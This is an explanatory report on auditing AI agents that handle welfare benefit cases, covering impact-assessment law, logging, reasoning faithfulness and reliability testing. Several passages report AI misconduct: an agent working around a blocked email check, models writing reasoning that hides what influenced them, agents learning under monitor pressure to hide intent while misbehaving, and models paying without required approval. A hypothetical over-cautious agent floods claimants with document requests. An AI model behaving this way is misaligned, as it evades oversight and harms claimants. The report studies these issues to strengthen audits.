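Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use certain high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. These rules are not yet in force. The EU postponed them when it amended the Act in May 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same date for the checks by deployers, the organisations that use a system.

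Of the three instruments, Article 27 is the least open to the single-decision criticism. Under the text published in 2024, the agency must first describe the processes in which it will use the system. It must then cover how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what happens if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. It must also update the assessment when any of this changes.

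The gap is more likely to come from what counts as high-risk. The 2024 text exempted some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment, unless they profile people. If an agency bought the seven steps as separate products, it could argue that the product that requests documents only prepares for an assessment. Auditors should check the wording of both provisions against the 2026 amendments before relying on them.

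The practical form of the assessment is also still open. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invites comments on a questionnaire that deployers could use. Mantelero's (2026) advice note for EU-funded researchers, in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, puts planning and scoping before risk analysis, though it is not official EU guidance. Rijo reports that researchers now have a method that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without averaging across rights. This avoids the problem with Canada's total, since a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk of losing one's income.

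In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for "high-impact" AI in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. Federal agencies must then test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train and assign people to oversee it, and give those affected a way to appeal.

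The definition covers actions as well as decisions, so it would include an agent that stops a payment. But it still focuses on the output closest to the harm. Nobody would naturally call a match between two names the principal basis for a debt, even though everything after step 2 depends on that match. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, while states administer unemployment insurance and food assistance.

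These instruments cover more than a single scored decision. All three include monitoring or updating after launch, and the Canadian and European ones explicitly extend to the process. But an agency can comply with any of them without listing the agent's steps, so the auditor has to add that list.

### Harms that leave no wrong decision

Australia's 964 cancelled payments all involved a process error, but not necessarily an outcome error. Outcome errors also happen without process errors. If an employer reports the wrong wage and neither the agency nor the claimant has reason to doubt it, the agent can perform every duty correctly and still calculate the wrong amount. An audit should count process errors and outcome errors separately, because better procedures might not prevent an outcome error caused by an employer's mistake.

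Neither count includes people who wait too long, send the same payslip three times or give up. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, study a court case about these harms in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, which served about 41.7 million people a month in the 2024 fiscal year. Applicants need an interview within 30 days, and in Missouri they had to phone a call centre to get one. Staff could not keep up. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and one plaintiff dialled ten times in three days. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, meaning the state refused people for not completing a step, without finding them ineligible.

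In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that Missouri's call centre for food assistance violated procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something a person is entitled to. As far as Daw and colleagues know, no court had previously found that an operational system such as a call centre violated this right. They call the problem "emergent arbitrariness". Whether people got food assistance depended partly on whether they got through on the phone, though no rule or line of code required this. They contrast this with an earlier case, *Barry v. Lyon*, in which an automated match had in effect added a condition for eligibility. The state could fix that by removing the match, but Missouri had no single rule to remove.

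The researchers model the call centre mathematically. The usual staffing formula, Erlang-A, assumes that callers who hang up never call back. People who need food assistance often do, and their repeat calls add to the load, so an agency that relies on the formula will hire too few staff. Suppose that 1,000 new applicants and 600 existing recipients due for renewal need an interview each week, and that staff can successfully complete 1,200. In the model's long-run average, 1,000 + 600 − 1,200 = 400 people a week eventually give up. If callers were more patient, they would wait longer and call more often, but the same number would give up. Only more capacity or less demand can reduce that number, so the researchers recommend combining new staff with changes such as shorter calls or less frequent renewals.

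An auditor reading the file of someone who missed the interview would find the denial correct, because the programme requires an interview. The judge looked at why the interview had not happened. An audit of casework should do the same. It should treat claims that the agency closes for missing information as a separate category and check whether each person had a real chance to supply it. Ordinary quality control is unlikely to catch these cases. SNAP's federal reviewers sample case files and look mainly for payment errors, but an eligible person who gave up received no payment for them to check.

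Daw and colleagues also cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which applicants could phone for an interview at a time that suited them. Approvals rose by 6%, so the old arrangement had kept out at least some people who were entitled to help. Not everyone who fails to complete an interview is eligible, though, and some have found work. About 30% of denials in Los Angeles were procedural in 2018–2019, which suggests that Missouri's trouble was extreme but not unique.

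An AI agent could cause this kind of congestion without making any wrong decisions. Suppose the agent in the seven-step example is more cautious than staff were and writes to an extra 10,000 claimants a month asking for documents, and half of them phone with a question. In the Missouri data, 54.5% of calls failed on average. If 80% of unsuccessful callers try again and each call is equally likely to fail, those 5,000 people will make about 8,900 calls (5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.545 × 0.8)). Everyone else in the queue will wait longer, including people whose cases the agent never handled.

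An auditor can find some harms only by comparing cases. Suppose the agency must decide within 30 days, and the agent takes 8 days on average for claimants with one employer and 26 for those with several. If every case meets the deadline, no individual file contains an error. But if recent immigrants hold several jobs more often than other people, they will on average wait longer for money. The scope should therefore include waiting times, the number of document requests per case and the share of claims closed without a decision on the merits, broken down by legally protected group. A difference between groups is not necessarily unlawful discrimination, but the auditor needs these figures to investigate whether it is.

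### Deciding what counts as correct

Auditors can count errors only if they can say what the right action would have been. Some steps have one right answer in law, and a computer can help check those. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) tried this on CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, by examining the explanations that counties give people in official notices.

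The researchers had a language model translate the provisions of the state's CalFresh manual into logical rules, each stored with its section number. For example, one rule makes a household ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. They then extracted the facts, the county's explanation and the result from 50 published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compared these with the rules. When the statements conflict, the solver also returns a small set of the rules involved.

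In one case, San Diego County ended food assistance for a man who lived alone because his income was above the limit for one person. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The limit in the researchers' example was $2,082. The solver found that the explanation fitted the rule. When the researchers changed the result to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and cited the section on gross income.

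They did the same for all 50 cases, which gave them 100 tests. The solver's verdicts were right every time in four of the five categories and 90% of the time for student status. The solver was much less reliable at naming the rules involved. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses relevant rules or names irrelevant ones, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

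The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the method would catch real mistakes, because the researchers created the contradictions by reversing the result. A notice that approves someone because their income is too high is easy to catch. Each test also involved a single provision, whereas real cases often involve several. More importantly, the method tests whether the explanation fits the rules, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say this does not establish whether the decision was right. The notice Ana Novak received would have passed, and so would San Diego County's if the county had used another man's wages.

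For an audit, the approach therefore needs facts from outside the agent's file, such as the original wage return and the claims register. It also needs a lawyer to compare each encoded rule with the statute and record the dates between which it applies. Relying on the agency's manual may be good enough for CalFresh in California, where the manual restates federal and state requirements, but an auditor who had encoded Robodebt's manual would have certified its unlawful debts. Once the rules have been checked, testers can try them on cases just above and just below every limit, and on each exception.

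Applying even a simple income limit may require judgment. CalFresh counts the income a person can reasonably expect to receive. The county expected the man in San Diego to work 14 hours a week at $12 an hour. That estimate hardly mattered while he was receiving unemployment benefit, because he would have exceeded the $2,082 limit unless he worked less than about two and a half hours a week. At his hearing, though, he said the benefit might be about to end. Without it, his monthly income would be $728.11, far below the limit. A solver can compare total income with the limit, but someone has to decide whether to include the benefit in the total. He also testified that he had been told the benefit would not count. If so, he was given wrong advice, a process error that checking the arithmetic would not find.

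Where the law leaves officials a choice, the auditor needs a range of acceptable actions. The auditor can set this range by giving the same file to, say, five experienced caseworkers, who review it separately and without knowing what the agent did. Each lists the actions they would accept and gives reasons, and a lawyer removes anything the law forbids. Suppose a claimant writes that a former employer has her payslips and is not answering. The range might include giving her another 14 to 28 days or asking the employer directly, but not closing the claim after a week. The agent's action is correct if it falls within the range and is based on relevant facts.

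Experienced people can share bad habits. For years, for example, Dutch officials and courts would have agreed that a parent with one missing receipt owed the whole year's childcare benefit. Including someone who represents claimants makes the panel more likely to at least hear objections to such habits. If the caseworkers disagree widely, the auditor should report that the agency has no settled standard for this step and leave those cases out of the error count. An agent can also stay within the acceptable range in every case and still be unfair across the caseload, for example by always giving one group 14 days and another group 28.

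### Working through the steps

The auditor should start the scope by listing the steps the law requires, before looking at what the agent does. A list taken from the software would have missed the fault in the Targeted Compliance Framework, where the software lacked a required human decision. The auditor then adds any other steps the agent takes in practice, since it may choose to phone an employer or search another database in some cases but not others.

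For each step, the auditor records the legal duty, what can go wrong, who would be harmed, whether the agency could reverse the harm, and who could notice the problem. The auditor should cite the provision behind each duty by number. The table below gives general descriptions instead because the seven-step agency is imaginary. It omits steps 2 and 4, which have a fuller table of their own.

| Step | Legal duty | Possible error | Who is harmed | Can the agency reverse it? | Who can notice? |
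|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read an alert | Act on relevant changes, including those that increase an award | Ignores a report that someone's hours have fallen | A claimant who receives too little | Yes, with back payment | The claimant, or staff who count unused alerts |
| 3. Obtain income evidence | Use evidence for the right person and period | Retrieves an annual total where the law requires fortnightly pay | People with irregular earnings | Yes, while better records still exist | The claimant, if the notice shows the figures; the employer |
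| 5. Apply the rules | Apply the law in force on the relevant date | Uses a rule that Parliament has changed | Everyone whose case depends on that rule | Yes, once the agency has found the cases | A lawyer or tester who calculates the award independently |
| 6. Send the notice | Give the result, the reasons and the right to appeal | Writes to an old address | A claimant who misses the appeal deadline | Only if the law allows late appeals | Staff who handle returned post |
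| 7. Change the payment or start debt recovery | Take only what is owed, after any required human decision | Cuts the payment before the time to reply has ended | The claimant and their household | The money, yes; an eviction, probably not | The claimant, but only after losing money |

Few auditors can examine every step in equal depth, so they should start with mistakes that are hard to reverse and that nobody outside the agency is likely to notice in time. By that test, step 2 deserves more attention than its small role suggests. Ana can see that her payment has fallen, but neither she nor an official reading the file can see the match that the agent passed over. Anna is harmed too, because her award stays the same despite her new wages and she may be building up a debt without knowing it.

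Step 4 needs a detailed entry for a different reason. The agent's worst mistake at this step is failing to send a letter, but the most common harm may come from sending letters too often.

| Question | Step 2: match the alert to a person | Step 4: request missing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Use personal data that is accurate and belongs to the right person | Give the claimant a fair chance to supply evidence or dispute it |
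| Standard of correctness | One right answer: the person named in the original alert, confirmed from the register; if the records cannot settle it, refer the case to staff | A range: any request that is necessary, clear and allows reasonable time; no request if the agency already holds the document |
| Possible outcome error | Wages count against the wrong person's award | The agency refuses or cuts an award that the missing document would have supported |
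| Possible process error | The agent accepts a similar name without checking the reference number, even if the match happens to be right | The agent closes the claim before the deadline in its own letter |
| Harm without a wrong decision | Payment stops for three weeks while staff resolve a doubtful match | The claimant sends the same payslip three times, or gives up |
| Harm visible only across the caseload | People from communities with many shared surnames face more false matches or longer checks | One group receives more requests, waits longer or abandons more claims |
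| Who is harmed | Both the person wrongly matched and the person overlooked | The claimant, and other callers if the letters fill the phone queue |
| Can the agency reverse it? | Yes, if it finds both people; late rent and other knock-on costs may remain | It can reopen the claim, but people who gave up may never return |
| Who can notice? | A reviewer with the original alert and the full register; the claimant only if the notice names the employer | The claimant, call-centre staff and advice charities; nobody, if the agent wrongly sends no letter |
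| Evidence to examine | The alert, every candidate in the register and the reason for the choice | The file before the request, all letters and replies with dates, and every claim closed for lack of a reply |

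## Keeping records from which a case can be reconstructed

An auditor can examine the alert, the register entries and the agent's reason for choosing Ana Novak at step 2 only if software saved them at the time. The case file may omit them, because it holds only what the agent chose to put there. The program that runs the agent should therefore automatically write a separate record every time the agent reads something or uses a tool.

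### What to record at each step

| What to record | Example from Ana Novak's case | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their source | The employer's alert exactly as it arrived, with the time | Whether the alert named Anna or Ana |
| Model and instructions | The model's version and settings, and the full standing instructions in force that day | Which other cases ran on the same setup |
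| Tool call, with its arguments and result | The search terms, the register searched and both entries that came back | Whether the agent had the right entry in front of it |
| Rule applied | The section of the law and the version of the calculator | Whether that rule was in force on the relevant date |
| Retries and failed attempts | A first search by reference number that timed out | Why the agent fell back on searching by name |
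| Handoffs | The file as the debt officer received it | Whether a warning got lost on the way |
| Approvals | The officer's name, what the screen showed, and the times of opening and approving | Whether the officer could have seen the mistake |
| Message to the citizen | The exact text, address, time of sending and any returned post | Whether Ana could tell whose wages the agency had counted |

Sources can change after the agent has read them. If the agent reads Anna's entry in a register in March and she moves house in May, an auditor who opens the register in June will not see the entry the agent saw. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' factual claims, which stores each claim with its source, the time and a hash of the source's contents. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. An auditor can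 fetch the source again, compute its hash and compare it with the stored one. If the hashes differ, the source has changed, but the old version can't be recovered from the hash, so the agency needs either a copy or a register that keeps its own history. Even if the hashes match, the source may be false, as when an employer files a false wage return.

The record has to contain the model's actual output. If an agency stores only the inputs to save space, it cannot reliably recreate the output by rerunning a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. Kadaboina explains that such models can give different outputs for identical inputs, even at the settings meant to remove randomness. Rounding differs slightly when the hardware processes many requests together, some models send text through different internal components, and suppliers update models without announcing it. The record should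 also contain the full state of the case at each step, so that investigators can later restart the case from that point to look for causes.

A record detailed enough to repeat a decision may not be enough to judge it. Solozobov points out that many logs hold the inputs and the model version, but nothing to show whether the right data was available or whether the conditions for a human override were met. At step 2, for example, an auditor would want to know that the agent could have searched again by reference number and didn't.

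Solozobov also accepts that a record of human review cannot show whether the person exercised real judgment. Timings help a little, because an officer who approves 180 debts in an hour spends an average of 20 seconds on each. But a slow approval is not necessarily careful, and the officer who raised Deanna Amato's debt did check her file.

### Five conditions for a usable record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from what an auditor needs to defend a finding. The finding must name an action and its context, state whether the action broke a rule, identify who or what was responsible, and rest on trustworthy evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the record, so the paper sets five conditions.

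Action recoverability means that the record contains enough detail to reconstruct what the agent did. The researchers measure it by coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the average share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. A log of Ana's case might include all seven steps (100% coverage) but only two of the eight necessary fields for each (25% fidelity). The log would look complete, but nobody could tell from it whom the agent had searched for.

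Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases around an agent's actions, such as retries, waiting periods and approvals. In the researchers' example, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied or found a way around the check. Counting the missing phases doesn't show how much is missing, because one phase may be a single step or a thousand. In benefits work, a missing phase could be the four weeks the claimant was given to reply.

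Policy checkability means that a computer could decide from the record whether the agent followed a rule. It covers only "structural policies", such as a rule that an official must approve every debt. It does not cover whether a letter was clear enough for its reader. Responsibility attribution requires a chain from the component that carried out an action back to the person or organisation that initiated it. Evidence integrity means that nobody could have altered the record unnoticed, and without it the other four are of little use.

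The argument that all five are necessary is persuasive, since any one can fail while the others hold. Nian and colleagues do not formally prove that the five are enough, or say how complete a record has to be. For a rule that protects people from unlawful debts, 95% completeness would be too low, because an agency that reviews 100,000 cases a month could have 5,000 that nobody can check.

### How one missing field defeats a whole log

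Suppose the law forbids the agency from sending a debt notice before the person has had a chance to respond. To comply, the agency must write to the person's current address about the suspected overpayment and set a deadline. It must then consider any reply, or wait until the deadline has passed. Suppose also that the agent has sent a debt notice to a claimant, Tomas Reid, and that two logging systems have recorded his case.

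| Event | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 3 March, 09:14: letter tool called, success | 3 March, 09:14: letter 52 sent about wages from Harbour Foods; address confirmed by claimant on 12 January; reply due 31 March; full text stored |
| Returned post | No entry | 1 April: checked, letter 52 not returned |
| Reply | No entry | 1 April: post, inbox and call notes checked, no reply found |
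| Calculation | 2 April, 10:02: calculator called, success | 2 April, 10:02: overpayment calculated from the Harbour Foods wages; rule and version stored |
| Debt notice | 2 April, 10:03: letter tool called, success | 2 April, 10:03: debt notice sent about the same wages as letter 52; full text stored |

The first log shows that the agency sent Reid two letters 30 days apart. It doesn't show whether the earlier letter was about the debt or confirmed a change of address, or whether it gave him 28 days or 42. More entries about server names and processing times would not help. The second log shows that the agency raised the right subject, used an address Reid had recently confirmed, and waited until after the deadline. The agency followed the rule, but a person would still have to read the letter to judge whether Reid could have understood it.

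Nian and colleagues prove the general result that a rule is decidable only if every field it needs is recorded for at least one of the relevant steps. Formally, F ⊆ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ, where F is the set of fields the rule needs and R₁ to Rₙ are the sets of fields recorded for those steps. If even one needed field is missing from all of the entries, the answer is "undecidable", however much else the log contains.

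This result follows almost directly from the definition, but it matters because every case uses the same log design. If the designers leave the deadline out of the log, an auditor can still find it in the letter, as long as the letter's text is stored. If the text isn't stored either, nobody can establish compliance in any of that month's cases.

The definition is stricter than an auditor needs when looking for breaches, because one or two fields may be enough to prove a violation, while proving compliance takes all of them. For example, if the notice went out an hour after the letter, the agency almost certainly broke the rule, whatever the deadline was.

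Ana Novak's case needs a different kind of entry, because the agent never wrote to her before the decision. If the log records no letter, the agent may not have sent one, or the logging may have failed that day. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest marking the start and end of every phase. An entry such as "step 4 started, no documents missing, no letter sent, step 4 finished" would show that the agent sent no letter and that the agency was in breach.

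An auditor can apply this test before the agent handles any cases. The scope already lists the legal duties for each step, so the auditor lists the fields each duty requires and checks whether the log's design includes them. If an auditor could use the log to check compliance with only 17 of 20 rules, the agency knows which three the log still needs to cover.

### Protecting the record against changes

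Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection.

| Level | How it works | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | People with access can edit the log freely | Someone changes an entry and leaves no trace |
| 1: append-only | The system accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones | No cryptographic link exposes a change to an entry's contents |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the one before by a hash, so a change to one breaks the links after it | Someone who controls the whole log rebuilds the chain |
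| 3: signed | A digital signature lets outsiders verify entries without relying on the agency's system | Whoever holds the signing key signs a false entry |

An agency that holds both the log and the key could in principle rewrite the whole log. It could rule this out by sending the latest hash to an outside body, such as the national audit office, every night. The agency has to start early, because signing an old log protects it only from that day on and can't show that nobody changed it before. Even a protected log would not cover everything an auditor needs. Officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt's legal advice, and no record of an agent's steps would have contained that advice.

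To answer the objection that such records are too burdensome, the researchers measured the delay caused by Aegis, a tool that some of them had built. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. By comparison, a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. If each of the 700,000 monthly steps in the example made one call, the delays would total about 1.6 hours a month across the whole caseload.

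False alarms would be a bigger problem. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate it would flag about 8,400 harmless steps a month, and claimants would wait while somebody cleared them. The test used ordinary calls such as database queries and file reads, so the rate in benefits work could be quite different. An agency can limit the delays by recording every step but holding up only those that are hard to reverse, such as opening a debt.

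These results show that detailed logging is technically feasible, but not that it produces a successful audit, because the researchers have not yet tested one running system against all five conditions. Aegis only partly meets the condition on responsibility, because it records which component acted but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

Recovering evidence after the fact works much less well. Nian and colleagues also tested a method that hides statistical signals in agents' text as they generate it, so that investigators can later work out which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in ordinary conditions, but identified the right agent only 22–24% of the time when the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. Even when it attributes text correctly, the method can't show whether anyone approved a debt.

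### Why the agent's written reasoning is not proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In Ana's record, that text might list the similar surnames and close birth dates as reasons for identifying her as the claimant in the alert. The agency should keep this text, but it doesn't prove that those reasons caused the model's choice.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking it a question twice, the second time with a misleading hint in the prompt. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the answer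 changes while the written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. Case files contain many potential hints, such as an old note calling a claimant uncooperative.

Anthropic traced the computations behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts that the company found cases in which the model wrote plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. That reasoning did not describe the computation that had actually led to the answer.

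Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and some findings are more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites work showing that models may keep writing long after they have reached an answer. Telling two Novaks apart is simple for a current model, so the reasoning at step 2 may be less dependable than the reasoning behind a complicated income calculation. This is an extrapolation from laboratory questions, and benefit cases may differ. Planted hints are also artificial, though *Lie to Me* (2026) refers to research that found frequent unfaithfulness in natural settings.

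An agent's final explanation may also differ from the reasoning it wrote along the way. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence in open-weight models. The record should include both the explanation and the reasoning where the supplier makes them available.

An auditor can still learn a good deal from the agent's written reasoning by checking it against the rest of the record. If the agent wrote that the reference numbers matched, the auditor can compare them. To find out whether the birth date really decided the matter, investigators can use a test described in *Position* (2026), which involves changing the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If the reasoning never mentions a claimant's nationality, that is only weak evidence that nationality made no difference.

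Training can make an agent's written reasoning less informative. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also describes experiments in which a second model monitored an agent's reasoning for misbehaviour. When the training pressure was too strong, the agent learned to hide its intent and kept misbehaving. An agency should therefore ask its supplier whether it has trained the agent to produce reasoning that looks acceptable.

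### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these logs are meant to help detect risks and substantial changes, and to help monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't require the same details when a system matches names in a benefits register, though an auditor would want almost the same list.

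Technical standards may eventually fill this gap. According to the European Parliament, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

Benefits systems have to comply from 2 December 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives an agency until 2 August 2030 if it puts its agent into service before the 2027 deadline and doesn't significantly change the agent's design. The agency in the example would review 3.2 million cases in the 32 months between the two deadlines. Other laws on official files and appeals would still apply to those cases.

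Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, agencies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out a matching duty for the systems' suppliers. Each duty covers only the logs under that organisation's control. The supplier might hold the prompts and model outputs while the agency holds the letters, so both could comply even though neither could reconstruct a case. The contract should therefore give the agency a full copy of the supplier's logs.

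Six months is too short a time to keep logs in benefits cases. The Australian department first wrote to Amato's old address in August 2017, and she learned of the debt 17 months later. If the department had deleted its log of that letter after six months, the evidence would have been gone for almost a year by the time she found out. It would be better to keep logs until the person can no longer appeal and the agency can no longer collect or correct the debt. A complaint should stop deletion immediately.

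Documentation about the system lasts much longer, ten years under Article 18 according to a guide from the vendor Flux Point Studios. After three years, an auditor might read how the supplier designed the agent but find nothing about what it did to Ana.

### Reconciling full records with data protection

Data protection law allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The retention duty in Article 26 is explicitly subject to that law. Keeping a full record conflicts with these limits at step 2. If a search returns 40 people called Novak, the record of Ana's case will contain data about 38 people who have nothing to do with it.

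Nian and colleagues list several ways to reduce the conflict, including selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but they don't establish which of these leave a record good enough for an audit. An agency can start from the list of fields that each rule requires. To check the match, an auditor needs the names, birth dates and reference numbers that the agent compared. No rule in the example requires the 38 bystanders' addresses or payment histories, so the log can leave them out. The agency should repeat the exercise after any redaction, since removing birth dates could make the match impossible to check.

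Flux Point Studios recommends replacing names with codes where possible. The agency can keep the key to the codes separately and use it only for a complaint or an audit. Staff who look for patterns across the caseload would then rarely need to know who anyone is.

Deletion takes more planning, because removing an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. The agency can avoid this by storing the personal data elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain. But a plain hash of a birth date is easy to match to the date, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and a computer can hash them all in a moment. The agency should therefore add a long random number to each item before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data.

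Solozobov's framework allows for lighter records in some cases and full ones in others, which would reduce both storage and intrusion. It would be safer to keep the full record for every case in which the agent reduced a payment, opened a debt or closed a claim, and for a random sample of the rest. An agency that kept full records only where the agent reported a doubt or a claimant complained within a month could miss important cases. The agent had no doubts about Ana, and someone whose notice went to an old address might not complain for a year.

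## Testing an agent before it handles live cases

With records like these, testers can run an agent on cases whose right answers they know and see where it goes wrong. They need to test whole cases as well as single steps, because small error rates add up across steps. In the seven-step example, an agent that got 99% of its steps right made at least one mistake in about 6,800 of its 100,000 monthly cases.

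### How mistakes overlap and get corrected

That estimate treated mistakes as independent, but in practice some cases are harder than others. Suppose the agent makes all its mistakes in the hardest 10% of cases, where it gets each step wrong 10% of the time. Its average error rate per step is still 1%, but only about 5,200 cases contain a mistake (10,000 × (1 − 0.9⁷)). The total could range from 1,000, if the same cases went wrong at every step, to 7,000, if no case went wrong twice. Testers can't work out from the step scores alone where in this range an agent falls.

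If the testers measured the 99% by giving the agent a correct file at every step, the score doesn't show what happens after a mistake. An agent might calculate 99% of awards correctly from correct files but still get the award wrong every time the file contains another person's wages. These knock-on errors don't increase the number of faulty cases, since each case already contained a mistake, but they increase the harm.

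Later checks reduce the number of faulty cases, but they catch some errors more often than others. Suppose an official checks every file before step 7 and catches 80% of the faulty cases, apart from those in which the agent matched the alert to the wrong person. The official misses all of those because the files look consistent. About 1,000 of the 6,800 faulty cases contain a wrong match. The official would catch about 4,600 of the other 5,800, leaving roughly 2,200 faulty cases, nearly half of them wrong matches. The agency could accurately report that its check had removed two-thirds of the faulty cases, even though the check would not have helped anyone in Ana Novak's position.

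### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language model may take different steps when it gets the same case twice, so researchers run each test several times. They report two measures that are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds in c of n attempts, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives these estimates:

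pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. The eight attempts form 28 possible pairs. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. Fifteen pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is weak evidence that an agent is ready for casework. The agency handles each case once, and even if it ran the agent several times, it could only pick out the successful attempt if it already knew the right answer. Estimating pass@k also requires testers to reset everything between attempts. If a debt the agent opened in the test register is still there on the next attempt, the agent is working on a different case.

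Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four recent models 50 banking tasks, such as reconciling returned payments, with eight attempts at each. In half of the tasks, the agent worked with a simulated bank employee who supplied information, approved requests and changed instructions. These are the results for those 25 tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved all eight times |
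|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 44.0% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 88% | 36.5% | 0% |

The scoring was strict because an attempt had to meet every requirement to succeed, but some of the failures would be serious in benefits work. On nine of these tasks, Rupawalla checked whether payments had the necessary approval. Gemini paid without approval or paid the wrong amount in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it made a payment, Sol in 13 of 63 and Opus in 11 of 61. Grok made neither error in 67 attempts, although it was the only model that had no task it solved on every attempt. In the other half of the tasks, the models reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of them.

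Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 customer-service and office-support tasks 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every attempt had had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have solved only about 0.03% of the tasks every time (0.665²⁰), so its failures must have clustered in particular tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when difficulty varies between tasks, the probability of succeeding in all k attempts at a task (pass^k) is at least as high as it would be for independent attempts with the same average success rate.

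Clustered failures are easier for an agency to find and send to staff, but they also mean that the same people get wrong decisions every time. An agent that always decided salaried people's claims correctly and self-employed people's claims incorrectly would be perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of consistency under which an agent gets full marks on a task it fails at every attempt. Testers should therefore never report consistency without accuracy.

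Rabanser and colleagues also compared 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Newer models have appeared since, but a newer model isn't always better at a given job. In the tests by Li, Ko and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of attempts and the later GPT-6 Astra in 58.3%, so an agency should rerun its own tests before it accepts an upgrade.

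### What existing benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring them, and a suitable one would save an agency a lot of work. In January 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues published a review of 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents. They looked for realistic public-sector tasks that depend on one another, as steps in a case do, and for measures of cost and fairness. No benchmark met all the criteria. Of the papers, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both. Eight benchmarks had linked public-sector tasks, but they covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security rather than benefits.

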